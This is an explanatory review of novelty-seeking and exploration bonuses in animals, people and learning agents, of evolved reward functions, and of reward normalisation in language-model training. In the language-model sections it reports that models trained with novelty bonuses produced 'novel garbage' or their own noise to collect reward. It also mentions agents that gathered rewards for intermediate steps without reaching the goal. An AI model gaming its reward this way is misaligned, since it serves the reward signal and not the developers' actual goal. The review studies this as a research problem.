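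The balance between fear of novelty and attraction to it differs between species. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (2025) reports that birds with specialised diets were more fearful of novelty than birds that eat many kinds of food. A specialist has less to gain from a new food, and may also find novelty more threatening because it rarely meets anything unfamiliar. But the pattern came mainly from 133 species with narrow to fairly broad diets. Of the three species with the broadest diets, two were highly fearful.

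People differ in the same way. *Adaptation and Validation of the Food Neophobia Scale* notes that people who are wary of new foods are no less willing than others to eat familiar ones. They also tend to find a new food less tasty than others do when they try it. Their wariness therefore seems to affect both their willingness to try a new food and the reward they get from it.

### How much is a new option worth?

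Monkeys often try new options first. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* describes an experiment in which two monkeys chose between a familiar picture and a new one. The familiar picture gave an even chance of 0.4 ml or 0.1 ml of reward, an average of 0.25 ml. The new picture had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of giving the larger amount, and the monkeys could find out which only by choosing it. Both monkeys consistently chose the new picture in the first few trials.

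The monkeys had good reason to do so even if they did not care about novelty. With about 50 trials in a block, a monkey that discovered a 75% picture in the first five could get an extra 0.075 ml on each of the other 45, or about 3.4 ml in total. It would lose less than 0.4 ml by spending five trials on a 25% picture. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a liking for novelty from a sensible interest in an unknown reward.

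Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, separated novelty from uncertainty about payoff. They first showed 15 people half of a set of landscape photographs several times, without payment. In the main task, people chose among four photographs, each of which paid £1 with a fixed probability, 33% on average. On a fifth of the trials, the experimenters replaced one photograph with another that was either completely new or from the set the person had already seen. People knew nothing about the replacement's payoff in either case, and new photographs paid no better on average.

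The team fitted a learning model in which each photograph started with an expected value that experience then corrected. New photographs started at £0.41 on average and previously seen ones at £0.37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. People varied widely, from a bonus of 53% of the starting value of a familiar photograph to a penalty of 17%. (They took home only a fifth of their winnings, so the average bonus was worth less than a penny to them in cash.)

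The bonus had no benefit in this task because the rewards for the new photographs were no more uncertain than those for the others. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that people use unfamiliar appearance as a quick sign of an unknown reward. Outside the laboratory, unfamiliar things usually do have unknown rewards, although manufacturers can exploit the shortcut by putting an old product in a new package.

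The value of exploring should also depend on how many choices remain. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, people chose an option they had no information about more often when they had more choices left. But people don't always adjust well. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that people searching for money explored too much, and that unfamiliar parts of the environment attracted them even when exploring was unhelpful. Their model linked the strength of this attraction to people's optimism about finding a larger reward.

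#### One value or two?

The 4 pence estimate assumes that novelty raises an option's starting value, and that this extra value fades as the person learns how well the option pays. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fits monkeys poorly. The monkeys chose among three images, and the experimenters occasionally replaced one of them with a new image. Models with a single value consistently underestimated how strongly the monkeys initially preferred the new image.

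Suppose a monkey's preference for a new image starts at 0.6 and nearly disappears after three trials, while the monkey corrects a tenth of its error about the payoff on each trial. If the model adds 0.6 to the image's starting value, more than 0.4 of that bonus will remain after three trials, which is far too much. A smaller bonus fits the later trials better but is too weak for the first.

Kasenberg and colleagues used a language model to repeatedly edit short computer programs, keeping those that best predicted the monkeys' choices, and then simplified the best ones. Eight of the nine resulting programs stored a value learned from reward separately from a "novelty trace" that faded on its own. If people resemble monkeys in this, 4 pence may be too low for their first encounter with a new photograph.

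This counts against the idea that the brain converts novelty and reward into a single currency before learning from them, but it is compatible with Rolls's shared scale. Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict choices well without working the way the brain does.

### Brain circuits for novelty-seeking

Brain recordings give some support to both views. In the experiment with photographs, activity in the ventral striatum followed errors in predicting reward and the extra error that a novelty bonus would produce. People with larger novelty bonuses showed a stronger effect in the striatum and midbrain. We would expect this if the brain treats novelty as extra reward, but the imaging could not show that the activity caused the choices.

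Other evidence points to a partly separate circuit. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, describes a pathway from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, to the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain. Activating parts of this pathway increased intense investigation and deactivating them reduced it, but milder investigation did not change.

In monkeys, many neurons in the zona incerta fire when the animal expects to see something new, and in bursts just before it moves its eyes to get access to a new object. Weak electrical stimulation there makes these eye movements easier, and inactivating the region reduces novelty-seeking. The pathway through the habenula to the dopamine neurons, which normally reflects predicted reward, was relatively inactive during this behaviour. The human and monkey results need not conflict, because new photographs might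 have yielded high rewards in the human task, while the monkeys were looking at new objects for their own sake.

Drug experiments are also inconsistent. In 2014, Costa and colleagues reported that raising dopamine levels increased monkeys' preference for new options. But in the human experiment that varied the number of remaining choices, drugs that reduced dopamine or noradrenaline function had no detectable effect on how often people chose the unknown option. Dopamine may strengthen novelty-seeking without being necessary for it.

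The usual methods for recording brain activity in people may also miss some of these signals. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) used magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, and found no sign that the cortex encoded the value of exploring after people saw the outcome of a choice. The method barely detects activity in deep regions such as the amygdala and striatum, where recordings in monkeys have found that signal.

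### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

The exact value of trying an option depends on everything the agent has learned about all of them. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* calculates it for a task with three options, one of which a new option sometimes replaces. The calculation has to cover every combination of how often the agent has chosen each option and how often that option has paid, so it soon becomes very large. Programmers often use a simpler rule, the count-based bonus:

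reward with bonus = reward + b / √N

The bonus is b/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the option, including the present visit, and b sets the size of the bonus. The formula uses a square root because the likely error in an average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. After 100 visits, the agent's estimate is probably ten times as accurate as it was after one, and its bonus is a tenth as large.

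Suppose a familiar option is worth 1.0, and the agent has visited it so often that its bonus is negligible. A new option is worth 0.6, and the agent's estimate is correct from the start. The agent takes the new option as long as 0.6 + b/√N is greater than 1.0, or

N < (b / 0.4)²

| b | Trials of the new option | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 56 | 22.4 |

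Because the formula squares b, tripling the bonus from 1 to 3 increases the number of trials about ninefold. With b at 0.3 the agent loses nothing here, but if the new option were worth 1.4 and the agent wrongly expected 0.6, it would never try the option and discover its mistake. With b at 0.5, one trial would be enough to correct it. The best b therefore depends on how often new options turn out better than expected, how much better they are, and how long the agent has left to use them.

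The familiar option's own bonus also matters if the agent has not visited that option very often. With b at 1 and 100 earlier visits, the familiar option is worth about 1.1 including its bonus, so the agent tries the new option only three or four times before going back. As the familiar option's bonus fades, the agent returns to the new one, but it makes the sixth trial only after nearly 15,000 visits to the familiar option.

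The formula includes no penalty for unfamiliarity, so an agent using it is most attracted to the things it knows least about. A designer could subtract a penalty that fades faster than the bonus. If N is the number of harmless encounters, the bonus could be 1/√N and the penalty 2/N. The net effect would be −1 at the first encounter and zero at the fourth, then peak at 0.125 at the sixteenth and slowly decline. The agent would keep its distance at first, then investigate, then lose interest. A cautious rat behaves roughly this way, although a rat that fell ill would need a much larger penalty.

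### Prediction errors and the noisy TV

Counting visits works badly when an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. A robot's camera, for example, produces a slightly different image every time. One alternative is to train a second program to predict what the agent will observe next, and to use its prediction error as the bonus. The predictor makes large errors in unfamiliar places and smaller ones as it learns, so the bonus fades.

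The method fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a screen in a simulated house shows 0 or 1 at random, and the bonus is the squared prediction error. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. A new corridor might earn a bonus of 1 on the first visit but only 0.1 by the tenth. Once the agent has explored the house, it will prefer the screen to anything worth less than 0.25 a step. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

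A reward for learning avoids this trap because the predictor's error on the screen never falls. In another method, random network distillation, a fixed neural network with random settings turns each observation into a set of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce them. Each image always produces the same numbers, so the bonus disappears once both images on the screen are familiar. A screen that kept producing new images could still hold the agent's attention, and would defeat a count-based bonus too.

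*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that several such rewards can favour noise over useful evidence. In the paper's example, a machine sounds an alarm once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever sound but turns off a display of random digits and colours. Play keeps the display on but never reveals whether the alarm will sound. The agent already knows the rule that generates the display, so it learns nothing from watching.

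With a reward for surprise, every optimal policy skips inspection, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. A count-based bonus has the same result over any period of 64 steps or more, because the display spreads the agent's observations over more kinds. For example, with b at 1, an agent that sees four kinds of observation 16 times each earns a total bonus of 26.7, while one that sees the same thing 64 times earns 14.6. The count-based bonus is a weaker incentive to skip inspection than the surprise reward, because the bonus for each observation shrinks towards zero and its long-run average is zero whichever mode the agent chooses.

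Viteri and colleagues also showed that rewarding an agent for the total information it gains about which possible world is real always favours better exploration, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each some chance at the start, and it doesn't discount future rewards. Their proofs concern the best policy for each reward, so they don't show how often a learning agent would fall into the trap.

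### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models to reason by having a model write out solutions to a problem and rewarding those with the right final answer. The model may settle on a few methods that work and stop producing others. Since 2025, several teams have tried to prevent this with bonuses for unusual or varied solutions.

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to measure novelty by converting each solution into a short code and counting how often each code occurred, but most solutions ended up with the same code or a neighbouring one. They then rewarded perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own text. To keep the model from writing strange text just for the bonus, they limited the bonus to a fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the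 limit is a third, a right answer can earn at most 1.33 and a wrong one at most −0.67. Wrong answers that the model gives confidently earn the least, because their low perplexity brings them little bonus.

The bonus raised a small model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2% to 50.6%, but its timing mattered as much as its size. When the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

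*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate counts without matching texts exactly. Each time a piece of text occurs, the program flips a virtual coin that gives 1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the result from the text. After one occurrence, the network can learn the result exactly, and the square of that result is 1. After n occurrences, its best prediction is the average of the flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. The square of the network's output therefore estimates how rare the text is, and similar texts share an estimate.

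With this bonus, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.5% to 42.2% under one training method and from 42.2% to 44.9% under another. Zhang and colleagues had to filter the bonus as well as limit it, because the model generated its own noise just to earn it. They removed bonuses for pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters.

Other teams have changed what counts as novel. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures diversity from the model's internal activity, on the grounds that simple counts do not suit so many possible texts. *DSDR* (2026) rewards variety only among correct solutions, and reports higher accuracy and a higher chance of finding at least one correct answer in several attempts.

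A novelty bonus does not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searched for information solved a net four more problems after training that rewarded only correct answers, but gained fewer when training also rewarded new search strategies. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus had little to add. The comparison is only suggestive because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

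#### When the bonus does harm

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found clearer evidence of harm. They used random network distillation to reward unfamiliar solutions. When they gave the bonus to wrong answers too, training became unstable, because the model could increase its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". Restricting the bonus to correct answers solved that problem, but all three models still scored slightly lower in mathematics than they did without the bonus. The smallest scored 45.1% instead of 45.6%, although its answers were more varied.

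The bonus also left the models with weaker general abilities, such as factual knowledge and following instructions, than they had before training. The training reward covered only mathematics, so it did not correct damage to other skills. The losses were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum suspect that longer training would increase them.

These results may differ from the gains in 2025 because the earlier teams limited their bonuses more tightly. The starting models also differed. Dai and colleagues began with one that averaged only 9.2% on their tests, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum's had already learned to solve many of the problems, so they may have had less left to discover with the bonus.

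Their remedy was to train two copies of a model, an explorer and a student. The explorer received the novelty bonus. The student learned from the explorer's shortest correct solutions and then trained with a reward for correctness alone. With the same total number of training steps, the smallest student scored 48.9%, and 51.8% when the process ran for four rounds with several explorers.

The student did best when the explorer's bonus had a weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 2, the explorer gave nearly twice as many different answers to each problem as it did at 0.5, but the student's answers became less varied than the original model's. The student still solved more problems than the original model, because it had learned only from correct solutions.

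## Evolution as a search for good reward functions

A novelty bonus can help one language model and hold back another, so the best reward depends partly on the agent that learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built this dependence into a definition in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Their framework has four parts:

- a measure of fitness, F, which scores an agent's whole life
- the environments an agent might be born into, each with some probability
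- a learning agent, with its own senses, memory and learning algorithm
- a set of reward functions that the agent could inherit

The optimal reward function, r*, is the one that gives this agent the highest fitness on average:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent observes and does in a randomly chosen environment while learning from r. The agent never receives F.

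The framework contains two nested searches. During its life, each agent searches for good behaviour in its own environment. Selection searches for a reward function that makes this learning go well across all the agents' environments. If food is always in boxes, agents can inherit a reward for opening boxes, but each has to learn where its own boxes are.

One candidate reward function rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. The optimal reward function therefore can't do worse than this candidate on average, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it does better.

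### Opening boxes

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which it did do better. The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but after opening it, the agent had only one step to eat the food before it escaped. Each open box had a 10% chance of closing at every step. Each meal added 1 to fitness, and the agent was hungry again one step later.

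The experimenters tested 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table gives the best reward function found in each condition. A box is "half-open" for one step after the agent opens it.

| Situation | Food throughout life | Food in second half only |
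|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions encourage opening boxes, one by rewarding it and the other by penalizing it less, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with the second function spent the first half of their lives, when there was no food, opening boxes, so they could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents whose rewards depended only on eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

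The winning functions also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. With the best function that rewarded only eating, agents mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other functions led agents to keep both boxes open even longer than with the winning function, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. The reward for opening boxes therefore had to be the right size relative to the reward for food.

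The experimenters chose the 10% chance of closing so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment shows that rewarding something other than fitness can raise fitness, but not how often this happens.

### Hunger and thirst

In the 2009 experiment on hunger and thirst, food was always available in one corner of the same grid and water in another. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Agents lived for 75,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions.

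The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. After a meal, the agent received 0.5, or 1.0 if it was thirsty. The larger reward for a thirsty agent looks odd but probably had little effect, because an agent is free of hunger for only one step after each meal and is rarely thirsty on that step.

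Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst, and that penalty had to be close to 0.04. Some functions kept the agent hydrated for far longer, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little. Rolls's argument about oversized rewards applies here even though water contributed to fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

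These agents did not live long enough to learn the best behaviour. With unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning algorithm, a reward for fitness alone would have been enough. In a short life, the speed of learning also matters. Part of the benefit came from giving hunger a small penalty instead of zero reward, which makes untried actions look better than familiar ones. The simplest fitness reward, which was positive after a meal and zero otherwise, did very poorly in the hunger and thirst experiment. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any such push to explore.

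An agent may also lack knowledge. In another experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Each time the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its route using a learned model of the world, but the model did not include where the bird had already looked. It predicted food in places where the bird had found food before.

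Singh and colleagues report that a bird rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught 60.5, and one with the best reward function caught 408.7. The best function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This second reward made up for the faulty model by sending the bird through each corridor in turn. It had to persist as the bird learned, because the worm kept moving.

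Limits on planning have a similar effect. Suppose the simulated forager's numbers stand for fitness: the seed adds 2 and crossing adds 4 (5 for the berries minus 1 for the open ground). If its reward equals fitness, an impatient forager with a discount factor of 0.5 still eats the seed, because it values crossing at only 1.5. An extra reward of 2 for the berries raises this value to 2.5. The oversized reward corrects for the forager's impatience, so it crosses and gains 4 in fitness.

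### Why people value food as well as offspring

Economists have asked why people want anything besides offspring if evolution favours those who leave more of them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, answer that inherited preferences and individual experience contain different information. Fatty food was a vital source of energy for countless generations, so selection could build in a taste for it. Someone who valued only offspring would have to work out that eating fat helps to produce them. Individuals still have to find out for themselves where today's food is.

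In their model, fitness falls with the square of the distance between a person's choice, x, and the best choice, which nobody knows exactly. Ancestral conditions point to s as the best choice, while the person's own observations point to t. If λ (lambda) is the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the total, the best use of both is to choose λs + (1 − λ)t. The person doesn't know s, but will make this choice anyway if natural selection has produced the preference

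utility = fitness − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

Suppose ancestral conditions favour eating 10 units of fatty food, while a person's own observations suggest 4. If the ancestral information is three times as precise, λ is 0.75, the extra term has a weight of 3, and the person eats 8.5 units. If the two are equally precise, the weight is 1 and the person eats 7. If λ is 0.1, the weight is only 0.11 and the person eats 4.6. The extra term disappears as the person's own information becomes perfect.

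Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. An inherited fear of bears works well because hikers hardly ever have a good reason to approach one. They have many good reasons to cross a river, however, and can judge the conditions on the spot.

The example is an anecdote. The model assumes that people could not have evolved to be born knowing the ancestral information, which is reasonable because nobody is born knowing what fat does in the body. It also assumes that individuals can estimate how their choices affect their offspring, which few animals could do. The case for rewarding food directly is even stronger for animals that can't.

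### Rewards with a limited range

The size of a reward may also have to change with the animal's circumstances, because a brain's finite number of neurons can't produce unlimited rewards. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, add the limit that an individual can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness is almost the same. They then ask which happiness function would lead to the most productive choices under both limits.

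With the kind of luck they assume, the answer is a single step, where the individual is as happy as possible if the result reaches a reference point and as unhappy as possible if it falls short. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a forager can't detect differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. One route yields 50 fruits on average and another 48, with normally distributed luck that has a standard deviation of 10. If the reference point is 49, the forager has a 54% chance of being happy on the better route and a 46% chance on the other, so it can tell which is better. If the reference point is 20, the chances are 99.9% and 99.7%, a difference too small for it to detect.

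The reference point therefore has to stay close to what the forager can currently achieve. The forager can estimate this from its own past harvests and those of others, which is how Rayo and Becker explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their peers. They also predict that a neighbour's lasting success will make someone less happy at first, but that the effect will fade. Real happiness presumably rises gradually rather than in a single step, but by the same argument it should rise most steeply around the results currently in reach.

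In 2022 Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan tested a related idea on simulated agents whose reward depended partly on how an outcome compared with what the agent had come to expect and with a level it aspired to. These agents learned faster than ordinary ones and earned more from the task itself in a wide range of environments, though they were less happy as measured by their own reward function. The comparisons encouraged exploration by making familiar outcomes disappointing, but they did harm when the agent aspired to too much or had too many similar options.

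### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues scored every candidate reward function and kept the best, whereas in nature a reward function spreads only if the animals that inherit it leave more descendants. Ackley and Littman simulated this in 1991 with artificial animals. Each animal inherited a network that rated its situation, and it was rewarded when the rating rose. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longer than those that could do only one. Singh and colleagues point out that these inherited ratings resembled secondary rewards, which animals normally have to learn.

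Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let primary rewards evolve. Their agents gained energy by eating and used it up by living and moving. Having more energy made an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each newborn inherited two numbers from its parent, with random changes. One set its reward for food and the other its reward for movement, which could be negative. Newborns inherited no behaviour, so they had to learn to forage.

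Both numbers started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was strongly positive in nearly all the agents. The reward for movement depended on how densely the food was spread, which the experimenters varied by changing the size of the world.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (dense food) | 120,668 | 0.0045 | No clear trend |
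| Medium | 6,310 | 0.001 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Large (sparse food) | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive or negative, but slightly lower |

A negative reward for movement works like fatigue and saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive one helps newborns by getting them to explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy once they know how to forage. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. In the small world, food was so easy to find that agents survived with almost any rewards, and selection had little effect even on the reward for food.

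When the experimenters added a food with a fifth of the usual energy, its reward never settled and ranged from clearly negative to positive, while the reward for normal food stayed high. A negative reward for poor food might help by leaving agents free to look for something better. It is harder to explain why agents evolved a positive reward for poisonous food in most runs, even though they lost energy by eating it. They survived because they valued normal food more, so selection calibrated the reward that mattered most but left the less important reward for poisonous food with the wrong sign.

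#### Fear of predators

In later simulations, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators that learned to hunt and whose rewards also evolved. Prey inherited a reward or penalty for seeing a predator, and another for seeing other prey. A penalty for seeing predators, which works like fear, often evolved. But in two of the five main runs, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding. These prey also had strong rewards for being near other prey, which may have protected them by keeping them in groups.

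The two strategies could coexist. In one run, the prey split into a lineage that gathered in groups and another that turned away from predators, and the fearful lineage eventually became larger. When the experimenters gave the predators wider mouths, which made them better hunters, the prey evolved both stronger fear and stronger rewards for being near each other.

When the experimenters replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that drained 10 units of energy, about a third of what an agent needed to reproduce, all five surviving populations evolved to find the sight of a pitfall rewarding rather than frightening. Food was plentiful around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate what was elsewhere, and a well-fed agent could survive three or four falls. Many agents still died beside the pitfalls. The evolved reward reflected the combined effect of the danger and the nearby food, which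 a designer who considered only the danger could easily get wrong.

### What designers can learn from evolution

These models and simulations suggest an argument about artificial agents:

1. Natural selection has tuned the rewards of animals with limited lifetimes, knowledge and computation.
2. For a limited learner, a reward function other than fitness can lead to higher fitness.
3. Artificial agents are limited learners too.
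4. Designers should therefore search for the reward function that makes their agent do best at the goal, and not simply reward the goal.

The experiments with boxes, water and worms support the second step, and the third is true of any agent that learns from finite experience. But the conclusion also requires that designers can measure success, complete the search with the resources they have, and test agents in conditions like those in which they will work, and evolution gives reasons to doubt each of these.

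#### Rewards that misfire in new environments

A taste for sweetness led people's ancestors to ripe fruit, but it now leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. Rayo and Robson give contraception as another example, since it separates sex from reproduction.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) gave simulated agents a reward of 1 for reproducing and 0.3 for each coin they picked up, although the coins were useless. The population survived with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds but always died out with 50 or more, because the agents spent too much time collecting coins and too little eating and reproducing. Further learning only delayed the collapse, since the agents were still learning from the same reward function. Letting their bodies evolve did not prevent it either.

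Bailey then let mothers alter the rewards they passed on. A mother who had earned more from coins than she expected by her age passed on a larger reward for coins, and one who had earned less passed on a smaller reward. This rule encourages offspring to behave like their mothers, whether or not the behaviour is useful. It worked because mothers who wasted less time on coins had more offspring. The reward for coins fell towards zero, and the population survived a supply of more than 250 coins every ten seconds. But when the agents' bodies could also evolve, the population died out if the supply of coins rose quickly.

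The objection is therefore correct about any reward function that stays fixed while the world changes. An optimal reward function is optimal only for the environments used in the search. Designers can include more varied environments and repeat the search when conditions change, but they can't include conditions nobody has foreseen. An agent rewarded for the goal itself may still fail to reach it, but it won't learn to prefer a substitute such as coins.

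#### The cost of failed candidates

Natural selection improves rewards through the deaths of animals with worse ones, and whole populations can die out in the process. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the energy needed to stay alive by half, three of their ten populations went extinct. Doubling the energy needed to move killed all ten. In their work with predators, they discarded 8 of the 13 runs in the world with the most food, mainly because of extinctions. Their results describe only the populations that survived, so they may overstate how reliably evolution finds good rewards.

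Designers can confine the failures to a simulation. The boxes experiment tested 54,000 reward functions for 200 lifetimes each, a total of 10.8 million lifetimes, which is practical on a small grid but would be impractical with real robots. The search can be much smaller if the designer already knows what might deserve a reward. In the worm experiment, it only had to find the best balance between two weights. But a simulation always differs from the real world in some way, so relying on one increases the risk that the chosen reward function will not suit the real world.

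#### Whose goal does the search serve?

Natural selection favours reproductive success, which is rarely what a designer wants, but the framework works with any measure of success. A designer can replace the number of meals with the number of parcels delivered and search for reward functions in the same way.

However, the search favours any reward function that raises the score, even one that produces behaviour the designer forgot to rule out. Some reward functions in the hunger and thirst experiment kept the agent free of thirst for much longer than the winner. If the experimenters had mistakenly scored agents on thirst instead of hunger, the search would have selected one of these, and the agent would have eaten too little. Bailey doubts that anyone can write a complete measure of success for an open-ended environment, where agents face many tasks at once and new ones keep appearing.

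Designers can also go wrong when they guess at helpful rewards without running a search. Singh and colleagues endorse the standard advice that rewards should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. They mention agents that learned to collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the final goal. Their own reward functions also encouraged intermediate steps, but the experimenters accepted each one only after testing showed that it served the goal.

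The argument from evolution therefore supports a narrower claim, that searching for a reward function is worthwhile when the designer can measure success reliably, the agent learns poorly from that measure alone, and failures during testing do little harm.

### Does the gap close as agents become more capable?

In theory, the best reward function comes closer to fitness as an agent's limits disappear. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, with no separate desire for food or sex. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the extra term vanishes when the individual's own information is perfect.

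The forager example shows how this affects a reward function that suited a weaker agent. Suppose berries are worth 5 in good years and 2 in poor years, both kinds of year are equally common, and the forager knows which kind it is in. In a poor year it should stay at home and eat the seed, because crossing adds only 1 to its fitness. The table gives its average fitness with and without the extra reward of 2 for berries.

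| Forager | Reward equals fitness | Extra reward for berries |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient (discount factor 0.5) | 2 | 3 |
| Patient (no discounting) | 3 | 2.5 |

With the extra reward, the impatient forager does as well as a patient one. The patient forager doesn't need the extra reward, and if given it, will cross the open ground even in poor years. Improving an agent can therefore bring the best reward function closer to fitness, while making the old reward function worse than rewarding fitness directly.

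Something similar may have happened to people. Rayo and Robson note that fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times. People became better at getting many of the things their inherited rewards favour, but had fewer children than they could have supported.

The gap may not close in practice, because designers tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. An agent that can plan a hundred steps ahead is still limited if its only reward comes after ten thousand steps. The gap depends on how the agent's abilities compare with the demands of the task, so a designer who changes either should test the reward function again.

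## Balancing several rewards and penalties in artificial agents

Few designers have the resources to test thousands of reward functions, as Singh and colleagues did with the boxes. Most choose a few rewards and penalties by hand, and the training method then rescales and combines them into the signal the agent learns from. Rescaling and combining can each change how much a reward influences learning, even if the designer never changes its original size.

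### Putting rewards on a similar scale

Scores in Atari video games range from single points to many thousands. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same learning program on 49 of these games, one at a time, and counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1. This clipping let them use the same settings for every game. Without it, high-scoring games would have produced huge prediction errors, and the large corrections that follow can make a neural network's learning unstable.

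Clipping has the drawback of removing the difference between large and small rewards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. Agents trained this way ate pellets and did not chase ghosts.

In 2016 van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which keeps a running average and spread of the returns in a game. The network predicts how many spreads a situation is above or below the average. If the average is 10 points and the spread is 5, an output of 2 means 20 points. If high scores then raise the average to 20 and the spread to 10, the output has to become 0 to still mean 20 points. Pop-Art makes this change directly in the network's last layer, so the network doesn't have to relearn its earlier predictions.

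With Pop-Art, agents learned to chase the ghosts. But across 57 games, overall performance was about the same as with clipping, because agents did better on some games and worse on others. Pop-Art proved more useful in 2018, when Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 games and normalised each game's returns separately. This kept high-scoring games from dominating the shared network, while a ghost was still worth more than a pellet.

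#### Several rewards for one answer

Developers now often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, the required format and brevity. Many add the rewards together and then apply GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's spread. This erases the size of a penalty and can also erase differences between combinations of rewards.

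Suppose a model gives two answers to a question, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 point for its format. Each answer's training signal is its total minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the signals are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same signals. Training therefore strengthens the better answer by the same amount whether it met one requirement or both.

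Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them.

| Totals of the two answers | Signals if summed first | Signals if normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final step rescales the signals across the whole batch of questions. It stops them from growing with the number of rewards, but leaves the signals in the last row twice as large as the others.

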